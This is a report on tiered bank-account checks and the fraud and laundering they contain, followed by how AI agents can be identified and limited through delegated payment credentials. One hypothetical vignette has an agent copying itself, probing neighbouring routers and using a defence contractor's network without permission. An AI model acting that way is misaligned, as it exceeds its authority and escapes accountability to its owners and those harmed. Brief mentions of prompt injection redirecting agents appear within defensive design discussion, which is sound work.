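Firms often refuse to use simplified checks that the law allows. CGAP's *FATF’s Revised Inclusion Guidance* (2025) describes countries and financial institutions as reluctant to identify lower risks and many national frameworks as overly conservative.

Banks' incentives explain much of this. Suppose a basic account earns a bank $4 a year, and lighter checks add a one-in-20,000 chance each year that the account leads to a $100,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $5 a year, so the bank loses money by following the simplified rules. The bank may also be named in the newspapers if it wrongly admits a launderer, but it will probably never find out that it wrongly turned away a market trader.

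FATF holds that small transactions can carry a risk of terrorist financing. CGAP asks whether a small transaction of this kind is still less risky than a large one. Without a clear answer, a compliance officer can't be confident that any cap, however low, makes an account safe enough for lighter checks, so asking everyone for a passport is easier to defend.

Low revenue would discourage banks even if there were no penalties. Checking a customer's documents costs a bank about the same in staff time whether the customer deposits $50 or $50,000. Center for Global Development researchers argue that efficient checks can reduce this cost and make low-income customers more profitable. CGAP, writing about Mexico's scheme, says simplified accounts have done better in countries that don't force providers to offer free transactions. Free transactions attract customers, but a bank that can't charge for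 an account has little reason to promote it.

Foreign banks can also influence which identity checks a local bank carries out. A bank in a small country usually sends dollars abroad through an account at a larger foreign bank, called a correspondent. If the correspondent expects full identity checks on every customer, the local bank may carry them out even if its own regulator permits lighter ones, because losing the correspondent would cut off its importers as well as its poorest customers. Similarly, CGAP notes that FATF allows lighter identity requirements for transfers below $1,000 or €1,000, but large banks don't apply the exemption to cross-border payments because its design has led to different rules in different countries.

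Some firms go further and refuse, restrict or close accounts for whole groups of customers instead of assessing them individually. This is called de-risking, and CGAP lists refugees, asylum seekers, people on low incomes and non-profit organisations among those it harms. Under FATF's guidance, de-risking is contrary to the risk-based approach. But FATF's standards require firms to turn people away in some cases, such as when United Nations sanctions apply or when a firm can't complete its checks satisfactorily. A cautious bank can interpret the requirement about incomplete checks broadly enough to turn away almost anyone with unusual papers.

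### How many people move up

Nobody seems to publish a graduation rate for any of these schemes. Such a rate would be the share of customers starting at a lower tier in, say, 2022 who had moved to a higher one by 2025. The available figures show only how many accounts are at each level on one date. In Senegal, 55.1 percent of the provider's wallets were at the higher level, but customers with an identity card could register at that level on their first day, so the figure doesn't show how many people, if any, had moved up.

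Subject to that caution, the top levels can hold very few accounts. In Pakistan, where the levels run from 0 (lightest checks) to 2 (fullest), 26 percent of branchless accounts were at Level 0, 69 percent at Level 1 and under 5 percent at Level 2. Only 4 percent of the accounts opened in Mexico's first two years were at Level 3, though two years is a short time for upgrades. If large numbers of people routinely moved from the bottom level to the top, Pakistan's Level 2 would probably hold more than 7.3 million of the 159 million accounts.

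In Senegal, 52 percent of active lower-level users had no government ID, which presumably kept them from upgrading. The other 48 percent apparently had an ID but stayed at the lower level anyway. Some may have had an expired card or lived far from a kiosk. Many probably never received enough money to need a higher limit, so their staying at the lower level is not a failure of the scheme.

People can also move beyond a capped account's limits by opening another account. Banca de las Oportunidades' *Reporte de Inclusión Financiera en Colombia 2025* (2026) found that 76.9 percent of Colombian adults had a low-value deposit, the country's capped account, and 83.9 percent had a savings account. Since 96.5 percent had a deposit product, at least 64 percent must have had both. At most 13 percent had a low-value deposit but no savings account. Some of the people with both may have started with the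 capped account and opened a savings account later, a sort of graduation that the statistics on levels would not count.

Some rules use a deadline to move people to a higher tier. India's Small Accounts last for one year, and holders can extend them for another by showing proof that they have applied for an official ID. In Mexico, according to the Atlanta Fed, the bank would carry out a more thorough check on a Level 2 customer within 24 months. A deadline gets people to do paperwork they have been putting off, but it also means that someone whose ID application sits in a government office for two years loses the account.

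## Did account limits contain fraud and money laundering?

Where banks enforced the limits, criminals seem to have used capped accounts less than ordinary ones. The best evidence is a South African interview study, which covers only detected abuse. In India, by contrast, about $150,000 passed through a labourer's basic account, and he learned of it only when the tax authorities wrote to him.

### How a cap deters a criminal

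A cap lowers what a criminal can gain from each account, and what a victim or the bank can lose through it. Suppose a fraudster pays a student $50 to use her wallet, and the provider takes three days to notice. With a cap of $200 a day, he can move $600 and keep $550 after paying her. If the cap were $20 a day, he could move only $60 and keep $10, which is hardly enough to justify the risk of arrest.

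The earlier formula for exposure multiplied the number of accounts *N*, the daily cap *L* and the days before the provider steps in *T*. If each account costs the criminal *c* to obtain, his gain is at most

gain = *N* × (*L* × *T* − *c*)

When the part in brackets is negative, he loses money on every account and will probably go elsewhere. When it is positive, he can make up for a low cap by obtaining more accounts. It is probably positive under most real caps, because a cap low enough to make every theft unprofitable would also make the account useless to a market trader.

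Louis de Koker, a legal scholar, distinguishes several things that people mean when they call capped accounts low risk (*Money laundering and terror financing risk management of low risk financial products*, 2008). One is that the accounts are unattractive to launderers with large sums to move. De Koker thinks this is probably right in many cases, though research had not proved it, and he makes exceptions for launderers who are patient or have little money. Another is that governments tolerate some small-scale laundering because a system that caught every small tainted payment would cost too much and intrude on everybody.

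### Structuring and mule accounts

Customers can get around any cap that covers only a short period or a single account by structuring, which means splitting a large sum into smaller transactions. Like Nigeria's original tiers, South Africa's first rules for capped accounts, drafted in 2002, set no monthly limit. A customer could therefore pass R165,000 a month through an account whose balance could never exceed R25,000. In 2004 the government lowered the daily limit on payments out from R15,000 to R5,000 and added a monthly limit of R25,000.

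A launderer can get round a monthly limit by using more accounts. The South African rules allowed each person one capped account per bank, but banks did not normally tell each other who held one. Five institutions launched the best-known product, the Mzansi account, so one person could open five accounts under their real name, with a combined limit of R125,000 a month.

To go further, a criminal needs accounts in other people's names. A mule account moves criminal money for someone other than its holder. The holder may be an accomplice or may know nothing about it. Between November 2007 and April 2008, de Koker interviewed law enforcement officials and staff at banks that offered capped accounts, and they described a fairly consistent pattern. A criminal paid a stolen cheque into one account, divided the proceeds among several others and emptied those at different cash machines before the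 bank could freeze them.

Some of the accounts were in the names of people who did not exist. Others belonged to relatives, or to elderly customers who were new to banking and saw no harm in lending an account. Some criminals hired unemployed people, helped them open accounts and choose PINs, then paid them a small amount for the cards. One bank agent opened a large number of accounts in the names of acquaintances without telling them.

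### What the South African banks found

Mzansi accounts had more than 3 million holders by 2007. The banks' investigators, compliance officers and product managers agreed that criminals abused capped accounts proportionally less often than standard ones, and for much smaller sums. Law enforcement officials initially had a worse impression, because a handful of cases had alarmed them and some were calling every mass-market account a "Mzansi" account. After comparing those cases with crime in standard accounts, they generally accepted that the level of abuse was low.

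This finding rests on the judgement of bank staff, not on measured crime rates, because many banks' crime statistics did not separate capped accounts from others. Staff were also likely to miss laundering more often than fraud. A fraud victim who finds money missing will complain, whereas a launderer causes the bank no loss and pays its fees. Staff could miss laundering in standard accounts too, so this alone might not bias the comparison. But banks had trained staff to concentrate on higher-risk products, so staff may have found less crime in capped accounts partly because they looked less hard there.

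The investigators' observations about cash are more convincing because they are more specific. Banks with higher withdrawal limits had more abuse, especially from criminals splitting up stolen money. A thief who deposits a stolen cheque has to withdraw the cash before the bank notices, and a low daily limit means most of the money is still there when it does. De Koker suggested a cash-machine limit of about R800 a day, with larger withdrawals at a branch. Few poor customers would have noticed, since most of their transactions were smaller.

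### Caps that banks did not enforce

In May 2016 a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India warned bank compliance officers that the new Jan Dhan accounts could be very vulnerable to misuse as mule accounts. Mundra (2016), in *Customer Service in Banks*, described an idle account that had received and sent on large sums without its holder's knowledge. He found out when the income tax authorities sent him a notice. According to Rediff (2016), the holder was a daily labourer in Punjab and the amount was 10 million rupees.

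The bank had opened this account as a basic one with restricted transactions. Alan Gelb's *Balancing Financial Integrity with Financial Inclusion* (2016) gives the annual limit on deposits into India's restricted accounts as 100,000 rupees. If that limit applied here, the bank accepted a hundred times the permitted amount.

Identity checks were probably not the weak point. In Business Insider's *Jan Dhan accounts are vulnerable to frauds, can be easily misused*, Mundra said that checks at account opening had become quite good, and blamed the episode on poor monitoring of newly opened accounts. He called the banks' alerts "mostly primitive and generally ineffective." But he gave no figure for how often such cases occurred, and it is not clear that the labourer's account was part of the Jan Dhan programme.

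Some South African banks also launched capped accounts before they had systems that could enforce the limits. Organised crime syndicates knew this and targeted those banks. Compliance officers told de Koker that it was hard to persuade managers to pay for better software for an account that earned so little. Withdrawing the product would often be the cheaper response to serious abuse.

### Nigeria and the European Union tighten their rules

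After ten years, Nigeria stopped allowing people to open bank accounts without an identity number. In October 2023 Fidelity Bank blocked transfers to four fintech firms, OPay, PalmPay, Kuda and Moniepoint, over concerns that their lax identity checks had led to more fraud, according to TechCabal's *CBN directs four fintechs to stop onboarding new customers*. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular on Tier 1 Wallets and Accounts* (2023), dated 1 December, then prohibited new bottom-tier accounts without either a national identity number or a Bank Verification Number, which identifies a customer across all banks.

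Firms had to freeze existing accounts that had neither number, immediately if they were empty and from 1 March 2024 if they held money. The central bank also ordered strict compliance with the bottom-tier limits, which BusinessDay gives as 50,000 naira a day and a balance of 300,000 naira. The order suggests that some firms had been letting customers exceed those limits.

On 26 April 2024 a Nigerian court allowed the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission to freeze at least 1,146 accounts over unauthorised foreign-exchange dealing (Techpoint Africa, *CBN stops account openings for fintechs*, 2024). At about the same time, the central bank told the four fintechs to stop accepting new customers. One executive told TechCabal that the pause was linked to an audit of the firms' identity checks. By early June the central bank had lifted the ban and PalmPay was signing up customers again (Ekebuike,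 2024).

The pause does not prove that low-tier accounts had failed. It came when the naira had hit record lows and the government was pursuing currency traders. TechCabal found that 10 percent of the frozen accounts were at fintechs, with most of the rest at commercial banks. Whether 10 percent is a lot depends on the fintechs' share of all accounts, and the reports do not give the tiers of the frozen ones. The pause also blocked every new customer, however good their documents, so the central bank was evidently not relying on tiers to solve the problem.

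The European Union's concern was terrorism. In 2015 its rules let people buy a prepaid card worth up to €250, or load up to €2,500 a year onto a reloadable one, without showing identification. After the Paris attacks that November, the French finance minister called for tighter rules (FinTech Futures, *In Wake of Paris Attacks, France Eyes Stricter Prepaid Rules*, 2015). A French government paper alleged that cards bought in Belgium had helped the attackers prepare. According to Agence Europe's *France wants to toughen up controls on electronic currency*, French customs had also seized a Panamanian card loaded with €250,000.

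The Panamanian card is weak evidence for a lower cap. It held a thousand times the EU limit for a single-use card, so whoever loaded it was not relying on that limit.

In July 2016 the European Commission proposed cutting the limit for anonymous single-use cards to €150 and banning anonymous use online. FinTech Futures' *EC AML Proposal Would Ban Anonymous Use of Prepaid Cards Online* raised doubts about how the attackers had used the cards and what the new rules would have changed. The European Parliament nevertheless approved the resulting directive in April 2018 by 574 votes to 13 (NoCash, 2018). The directive included the €150 limit, according to *Cryptocurrencies and Prepaid Cards Face Closer AML Regulation in the EU* (Davis and Collins, 2018).

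The lower limit makes structuring more tedious, since someone who wants to spend €1,500 anonymously needs ten cards instead of six. Small payments still fit under the limit, and de Koker offers a reason governments worry about them. Terrorist financing, unlike laundering, usually comes before the crime, so officials imagine that a $100 payment will buy explosives, when it may well cover one of a group's many ordinary expenses.

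### What international evaluators did not find

Official evaluations of Mexico, India and Peru are more encouraging. Kazzaz (2020), in *Regulatory Analysis of KYC for Covid-19 in Emerging Markets*, reviewed reports on these countries by FATF and its regional counterparts and found that none required remedial action over low-tier accounts. Mexico's anonymous accounts had been identified as needing remedy in 2012. By 2018 they had become more popular, but FATF concluded that the Level 1 accounts did "not seem to be a major deficiency."

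Evaluators judge a country's laws and how well its controls work in general, but they do not sample accounts to measure how many hold criminal money. *Impact of the FATF Recommendations and their implementation on financial inclusion* (Celik, 2021), a study for the World Bank, reviewed 107 evaluations. Among countries whose rules specified when firms could simplify their checks, evaluators criticised 61 percent for simplifications that were not based on risk. They usually treated this as a minor fault, and Celik found no case where they criticised a simplification based on a sound risk assessment. An evaluation without criticism is therefore some evidence that a country can justify its rules.

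This evidence is much weaker on what happens in the accounts. Where countries let individual firms decide whether to simplify, 63 percent of the evaluations did not address whether the firms' choices matched the risk. Celik suggests that the firms may not have been using the option, or that the assessors may not have been paying attention. Neither explanation would mean that abuse was rare.

Suppose evaluators would raise no objection in 60 percent of countries where abuse was serious and in 90 percent of those where it was not. A report with no objection should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that abuse was not serious only slightly, from 50 percent to 60 percent. Timing is also a problem for India, because FATF's last full evaluation before Kazzaz wrote was in 2010, four years before the Jan Dhan programme began.

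### Linking accounts to people and to each other

Regulators have mostly responded to abuse by making it harder for one person to control many accounts. Gelb explains that this requires both a national identity system good enough to stop people from registering under several identities and banks that share their account holders' identity numbers. Without that sharing, one person can still open a restricted account at each bank.

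Nigeria's 2023 rules require a firm to retrieve a new customer's name and date of birth from the official database and to stop the application if they differ from what the customer has said. The firm must also record the account in an industry database, under the customer's number, within 24 hours of opening it.

With such records, a regulator can apply one limit across all of a person's accounts. Someone with wallets at four Nigerian firms could hold 300,000 naira in each, or 1.2 million in all, whereas a limit per person would keep the total at 300,000. The 2023 circular creates the records needed for a combined limit but does not set one. De Koker raised the idea of a central database in 2008 and warned that it would have to protect customers' privacy and remain affordable. Asking applicants whether they have an account elsewhere is cheaper, but a launderer would lie.

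The burden falls on people who have no identification number, and TechCabal points out that the central bank's own 2013 policy was meant to bring them into the banking system.

A unique number also does little to stop mules, since each has a genuine number and opens a genuine account. To find them, a provider has to look for signs that one person controls several accounts. If twelve wallets in twelve names all log in from the same phone, the provider should probably freeze them and investigate. It can also look for wallets that keep passing money on to the same recipient. A phone number is less reliable than the device, because a criminal who knows enough about a customer can get the phone company to move that customer's number to a new SIM card.

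TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud* reports that the Reserve Bank of India has introduced MuleHunter.AI, software to detect mule accounts, and that 26 banks were using it when the government described it to parliament. Banks were also advised to monitor payments in real time and analyse the networks between accounts. The government said misuse of mule accounts had increased as digital payments grew. That would happen even if the proportion of bad accounts stayed the same, so it is hard to tell whether basic accounts have become riskier.

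For simpler monitoring, De Koker recommends asking new customers where their income comes from and how they expect to use the account. The answers help even if nobody verifies them, because an investigator can quickly close a case if an odd payment fits what the customer said at the start.

### Penalties, and criminals who adapt

Gelb argues that penalties, like identity checks, should be proportionate to risk. He compares an identity check to a fingerprint scanner, which can mistakenly admit an impostor or reject someone entitled to enter. A nuclear facility should accept many wrongful rejections to keep one impostor out, but a health insurance scheme for poor people should not. A security firm that lets an impostor into the nuclear facility should also face a much larger fine than one that lets an ineligible patient see a doctor.

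Between January 2010 and March 2015, the average US money-laundering penalty against a bank was $80.6 million, according to Gelb's calculations, and individual penalties ranged from $25,000 to $500 million. The largest seem to have been for egregious and wilful violations, but a bank deciding whether to serve a market trader could not easily tell from these fines what a mistake with her account would cost.

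For small accounts, he proposes that regulators penalise a bank for failing to do the required checks, not for each crime that gets past them. Fines would rise with the seriousness and persistence of the failure, up to a reasonable maximum. He also argues that regulators should not try to eliminate all crime from the formal system, because doing so would drive payments into cash.

This seems right, but a lot depends on which checks are required. The Punjab labourer's bank could have collected the right documents and still allowed 10 million rupees through his account. If the required checks end when the account opens, a bank can satisfy Gelb's rule while ignoring its own caps. The rule should also require the bank to enforce its caps and do reasonable monitoring.

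*The money laundering risk posed by low‐risk financial products in South Africa* (De Koker, 2009) reports from interviews that abuse was low, but this finding covers only the first few years of the accounts. De Koker warns that controls that work now may not keep working. He expects low-risk accounts to become riskier as criminals find ways around the restrictions and as tighter checks on standard accounts give them more reason to try.

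He therefore advises regulators to keep comparing abuse in capped accounts with abuse in standard ones. The comparison protects customers as well as banks, because without it a few alarming cases can lead a government to impose disproportionate controls. Some South African officials had already suggested tightening the rules for capped accounts because of such cases.

### Which control did the most?

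Of the controls on these accounts, the cap most plausibly limited the loss from each one. South African banks followed the same basic identity rules, but those with higher withdrawal limits had more abuse. The banks may have differed in other ways, but investigators said thieves were racing to withdraw cash, which makes the link plausible. Banks probably lost little protection when they stopped requiring proof of address because, as de Koker points out, someone who can obtain a false identity document can usually produce a false utility bill as well.

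In South Africa, customers could open some accounts by phone, with a limit of R1,000 a day. The bank checked the applicant's identity number against a database but never met the applicant. Banks reported that criminals targeted these accounts less than other capped accounts. However, there were far fewer of them, and criminals may not yet have understood how they worked. The closer monitoring that the rules required may also have helped.

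There is less direct evidence for monitoring, but a cap depends on it, because a person or software must add up the payments and stop any that would exceed the limit. In Punjab that apparently did not happen, and the restrictions on the account made no difference.

Linking accounts to unique people limits the number of accounts, *N*, rather than the loss from each. There appear to be no figures comparing fraud in Nigeria's bottom tier before and after it required identity numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown. The reasoning is sound for human customers, who cannot copy themselves. A criminal who has used up his own allowance has to find and pay another person for each new account, and any of these people might talk to the police.

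## How can an AI agent be identified?

Unlike a bank customer, an AI agent can be copied. An operator can start a thousand copies of a purchasing agent and delete them a few hours later. A supplier sees one customer if the copies share a login, or a thousand if each has its own. The developer of the underlying model can also replace it, so that an agent with the same name and password makes different decisions the next day.

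Most organisations have not tried to tell their agents apart. *AI Identity* cites a finding that 21.9 percent give agents their own identities. Another 45.6 percent use shared API keys (passwords that one program uses to access another), and the rest let agents use credentials issued to people. If five agents share a key and one of them orders 4,000 hinges, the supplier can't tell from its records which one placed the order, and the company can't cut that agent off without cutting off the other four.

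### How many agents are there?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. Someone asks an AI agent to speed up their home internet. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the connection. The original agent and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

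One proposal distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it, much as bank identity checks do. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into stable units with coherent goals, so that a court could penalise the unit itself. On this view, the law will need both, because an owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful owner can't foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. The law already punishes a violent employee as well as, or instead of, the employer.

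A penalty deters only if it falls on something that cares about it. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna is blamed for whatever either does. Punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour if Betty doesn't care about Anna. It also won't work if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, because Betty will carry on for both. Copies of an AI agent might resemble the twins in either case. Outsiders can't easily find out which, since two copies can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

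One proposed solution is a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. A managing agent would hold the company's master key and issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to inspect network settings or spend up to $100. The law would treat anything signed with a valid key or permission as the company's act. Nobody would need to count the agents inside the company, and it couldn't escape a debt by arguing that one of them had exceeded its instructions.

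The authors expect thick identity to follow from this arrangement. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve anything, so the managing agent would share broad powers only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps that shared these powers carelessly would lose their assets and disappear.

Suppliers and banks would check A-corps against a public registry. It would record each company's owners and public keys, and could also list what each key may be used to buy, up to what amount, in which markets and until what date. An order outside those permissions would fail, like a card payment above the cardholder's limit. The credential need not show the supplier who owns the A-corp, but the proposal would also put ownership on public record, so a supplier could presumably look it up. Eventually, agents that deal with the public would have to register, and businesses would have to check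 their registration. A voluntary scheme would not help a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with.

The thin half of this proposal is convincing, and it could use the same kind of certificates that web browsers already check billions of times a day. The thick half is more speculative. The paper's online simulation, in which language models adjust their behaviour as the payoffs change, is some evidence that AI systems respond to legal incentives. But an agent in the middle of a task may react differently to a lawsuit that might reach its owner a year later. The selection argument also depends on A-corps failing, and their creditors would bear part of the losses.

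Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability by default. If an A-corp with $500 in assets causes a $50,000 loss, the victim has to persuade a court to make the owner pay the rest. Courts can already do this when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. A hinge supplier with an unpaid invoice would probably rather deal directly with the furniture maker.

### What an identity can name

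The idea of IDs for AI predates these payment proposals. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, along with information other parties could look up. Arbel and colleagues list their proposal among the approaches that could solve the thin problem but not the thick one.

An ID could name any of several things, including an instance of an agent, and the choice affects what a supplier can check and whom it can pursue if something goes wrong.

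| What the identity names | What a counterparty can check | Whom a victim can pursue |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | That a particular program is running on an expected machine | Nobody directly; server records may lead to the operator |
| Model version | Which model the operator claims to use | Perhaps the developer, if the model itself was at fault |
| Operator | Which firm runs the agent, and its reputation | The operator, for faults in its service |
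| Principal | Who is buying, and whether they authorised it | The buyer, for the price and for what they authorised |
| Legal entity created for the agent | Its registration, owners and permissions | The entity's assets, and sometimes its owners |

Cloud systems already issue short-lived certificates to running programs. *AI Identity* considers these certificates the most mature part of agent identity, but notes that they authenticate the container and not its contents. A valid certificate shows that the expected program sent the order, but not what the program will do next.

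A model version doesn't distinguish between the agents of two firms that run the same model, even if one firm uses it to buy hinges and the other to write poems. The version is also hard to verify. Developers publish descriptions called model cards, but a model card doesn't prove that a given server is running the model it describes, so the supplier has to take the operator's word for it.

For the $180 order, the supplier cares most about the principal, who owes the money. If a software fault makes the agent send the same order every second, the supplier needs to reach the operator, who can stop it. A useful credential therefore names both. Thomas Hardjono of MIT, whose analysis appears in GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), counts five parties in a typical payment by an agent: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, the payment startup and the bank. (GLEIF, the Global Legal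 Entity Identifier Foundation, oversees a worldwide system of identifiers for companies and other organisations.) When software starts the payment, what these parties owe each other is unclear by default.

### How a delegation credential works

A delegation credential proves that an identified person has given an agent a particular authority. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (January 2025), by Tobin South, Samuele Marro, Thomas Hardjono and colleagues, proposes creating these credentials by extending the standards that websites already use for logins.

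The method relies on pairs of cryptographic keys. The holder of a private key uses it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. For example, the furniture maker's mandate for hinges and screws, which allows up to $250 per order and $1,000 per month and expires on 31 March, could be signed this way.

1. An issuer that the supplier trusts checks that the furniture maker exists and that its purchasing manager may buy on its behalf. It signs a credential recording both facts.
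2. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret.
3. The manager signs a mandate that contains the agent's public key, the limits and the expiry date.
4. The agent prepares its $180 order, signs it with the private key and sends it to the supplier with the mandate and the manager's credential.
5. The supplier's software checks the signatures, the scope, the expiry date and whether anyone has revoked the mandate.

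The signatures form a chain in which the issuer vouches for the manager, the manager vouches for the agent's key, and that key signs the order. A thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the private key. The supplier then compares the order with the mandate and confirms that hinges are on the list, $180 is below $250, and 31 March has not passed. Finally, it checks the issuer's or the manager's list of cancelled credentials. If all checks pass, it ships the hinges and keeps the signed order in case of a dispute.

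The monthly limit is harder to check. If the agent has already spent $900 elsewhere this month, this order would take it over $1,000, but the supplier can't see those purchases. GLEIF distinguishes between the mandate's text, which stays fixed, and its state, such as how much of a limit the agent has used. Someone who sees all of the agent's payments, probably its bank or payment provider, has to keep the running total.

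The private key also needs protection from the agent itself, because a model that can read the key might reveal it in response to a cleverly worded request. GLEIF describes a design by the security firm Terminal 3 in which the model is untrusted and can only plan. Separate software on secure hardware holds the keys, applies the mandate's rules and signs the order.

### Sub-agents

Suppose the purchasing agent passes the job to a sub-agent that specialises in finding cheap hardware. The purchasing agent signs a second mandate that allows the sub-agent to buy only hinges, only from this supplier, for up to $200, until midnight. The sub-agent attaches both mandates to its order, and the supplier checks both. The earlier rule for combining permissions applies again, so the order must satisfy both.

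If the purchasing agent had mistakenly written $2,000 in the second mandate, the limit would still be $250 per order, provided the supplier checks every mandate in the chain, not just the last one.

However, narrowing each mandate doesn't limit total spending. The purchasing agent could give ten sub-agents mandates of $200 each, and together they could spend $2,000, twice the manager's monthly limit. To enforce that limit, all their spending would have to count toward one running total, and whoever keeps it would need to recognise that all ten mandates trace back to the same manager.

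*AI Identity* found no deployed standard for checking such chains. GLEIF has not settled whether an agent should be allowed to issue mandates to other agents or whether a person should issue one to each sub-agent. Having a person issue each mandate is safer, but it would slow down an operator who creates hundreds of sub-agents for tasks that last a few seconds.

### Cancelling a mandate

If the manager sees the agent ordering the wrong hinges, she can revoke its mandate at once, but the revocation works only when suppliers learn of it. A supplier that downloads the list of cancelled mandates once an hour could accept the agent's orders for up to another hour. In the earlier formula for exposure, this delay is part of *T*, the time before someone steps in.

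Checking for fresh records more often requires more servers. GLEIF estimates that low-risk consumer purchases in the United States, such as rides and groceries, amount to about 28 million payments a day. With recent keys and revocation records already stored, one server could check a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond and process all of those payments in under a day. Fetching fresh records every time would take several seconds per chain and keep thousands of servers busy. These estimates are rough, but the gap is so large that a big payment system would almost certainly have to rely on stored records.

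Even the cheaper check may cost too much for very small payments. On one network in May 2026, agents' payments over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for data and online services, averaged about $0.39. In GLEIF's scenario of a million agents each making 10,000 payments a day, checking a payment could cost as much as the payment itself.

A sensible supplier might use hour-old records when selling a $3 box of screws but fetch fresh ones for a $5,000 machine. GLEIF leaves open who should decide how old the records may be and who should bear a loss that occurs before they are updated.

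Issuers can also avoid much of the problem by making credentials expire quickly. An agent with a five-minute credential has to keep requesting new ones, and the issuer can refuse as soon as the manager objects. But the agent then depends on the issuer staying online.

### Login standards and KYAPay

The most widely used starting point is OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that OAuth works well when one organisation controls both the agent and its tools. It works less well when agents cross between companies or keep working after the user has left.

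Many agents use a person's login, so websites can't distinguish the agent from the person. If a purchasing manager and an agent share a password for a supplier's shop, the shop's records won't show which of them ordered 4,000 hinges. South recommends that agents prove they are acting for someone while remaining distinguishable from that person. He also warns that users who face thousands of permission requests will start approving them by reflex. A mandate with limits avoids some of those requests, but the user then has to decide in advance what an agent might need.

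KYAPay is a newer format for a signed token, a short-lived credential that an agent presents to a website. *KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) defines separate fields for the person or organisation behind the purchase, the platform that runs the agent, and the agent itself. A shop could therefore block one bad customer or one faulty agent without blocking everybody on the platform. A related token carries the payment details. The issuer has to verify the buyer before issuing either token, so buyers cannot pay anonymously.

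The shop accepts tokens only from issuers it already trusts. It then checks the signature and the expiry time, and confirms that the token was meant for this shop. In the paper's example, a token lasts five minutes. With the recommended allowance of 30 seconds for clocks that disagree, a stolen token would work for up to six minutes by the paper's formula. An issuer can also tie the token to the agent's key, which makes a stolen copy useless at any shop that checks the key.

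The privacy rules make caps per person harder to enforce. The shop normally receives an opaque number for the customer instead of a name. The number stays the same when the customer changes agents on one platform, but it is different at every shop and on every platform, so only the issuer can tell that a customer using two platforms is one person. Any cap per person would have to rely on the issuer, and if the customer used two issuers, they would have to share records, as Nigerian banks do.

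None of the fields that Agarwal and Jones define for the agent records which model it uses, although issuers may add fields. An operator could switch models and the shop would see the same agent.

The 16 November 2026 version is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no formal standing there. It reports some early production use. *KYAPay Token Exchange* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how an agent could exchange a KYAPay token for an ordinary OAuth token, which a website could accept without replacing its login system.

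### Company identifiers and NIST

GLEIF's approach starts with the company. More than 3.4 million organisations have a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart. Its digital version, the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI), lets a company issue signed credentials to its officers. *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, by GLEIF's chief executive (Kech, 2026), explains that the vLEI can show whom an agent represents, such as a licensed importer in Rotterdam. A key stored in hardware can prove that a certain agent is running on a certain device, but not whom the agent represents.

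GLEIF proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential beneath the officer's credential. In its main example, a finance chief authorises an agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount for a set period. The agent, which never holds the company's bank login, sends its payment instruction with the whole chain of credentials, and the payment provider checks the chain before paying.

The officer credentials exist, but the agent credential is still a proposal. GLEIF has not defined the credential's exact format, and payment providers have no standard way to receive and check it. GLEIF also has an interest in concluding that agents need its identifiers. A furniture maker with six employees may well have no identifier, and a person shopping for groceries can't use one.

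The US standards institute, NIST, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify and authorise agents and keep records of what they do. It also asked how to guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

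In November, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (the NCCoE), still described a "potential" project and invited further comments. The NCCoE now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the earlier paper had "AI". NIST has published a summary of the responses, but a company that wants to give its agents credentials this year has no NIST design to follow.

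### Which claims can someone verify?

Banks distinguish identification from verification, and the same distinction applies to agents. An agent that tells a supplier it is the furniture maker's purchasing assistant has identified itself, but the supplier has not yet verified the claim.

A supplier with the right software can already confirm that a company exists, that an issuer it trusts has checked a manager's role there, that the manager signed a mandate and that the holder of the agent's key signed the order. It can also confirm that the order fits the mandate's fixed limits and that nobody had revoked the mandate when the records were last updated. How much this proves depends on the issuer's initial checks, because every later signature will still be valid even if the issuer accepted a forged company document.

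Claims about how an agent works are harder to verify. *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes a standard label for agents, similar to a nutrition label, on which different experts sign different facts. For example, a security firm might sign the security facts and a compliance consultancy the regulatory ones. This is better than relying on the seller's description, but each signature records only the signer's opinion at the time of the test. If a developer signs a statement about its own model, the signature doesn't provide independent verification.

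According to GLEIF, there is no settled way to prove, at the moment of payment, that an agent is running in the configuration its principal authorised. Even with that proof, the supplier couldn't predict the agent's behaviour, because the same model can give different answers to the same request. An attacker can also redirect an agent through prompt injection without stealing its keys or altering its mandate.

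A valid credential is therefore no evidence that an agent is reliable. If the furniture maker had needed only $18 worth of hinges, the $180 order would still have passed every check.

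## What limits do payment systems for AI agents already apply?

If the furniture maker's manager had limited the hinge order to $25, the mistaken $180 order would have failed. Several payment systems now let users set limits like this, and a shop or payment firm checks them before any money moves. Because users choose most of these limits themselves, the limits can protect the furniture maker from its own agent, but they do much less to protect other people from a dishonest furniture maker.

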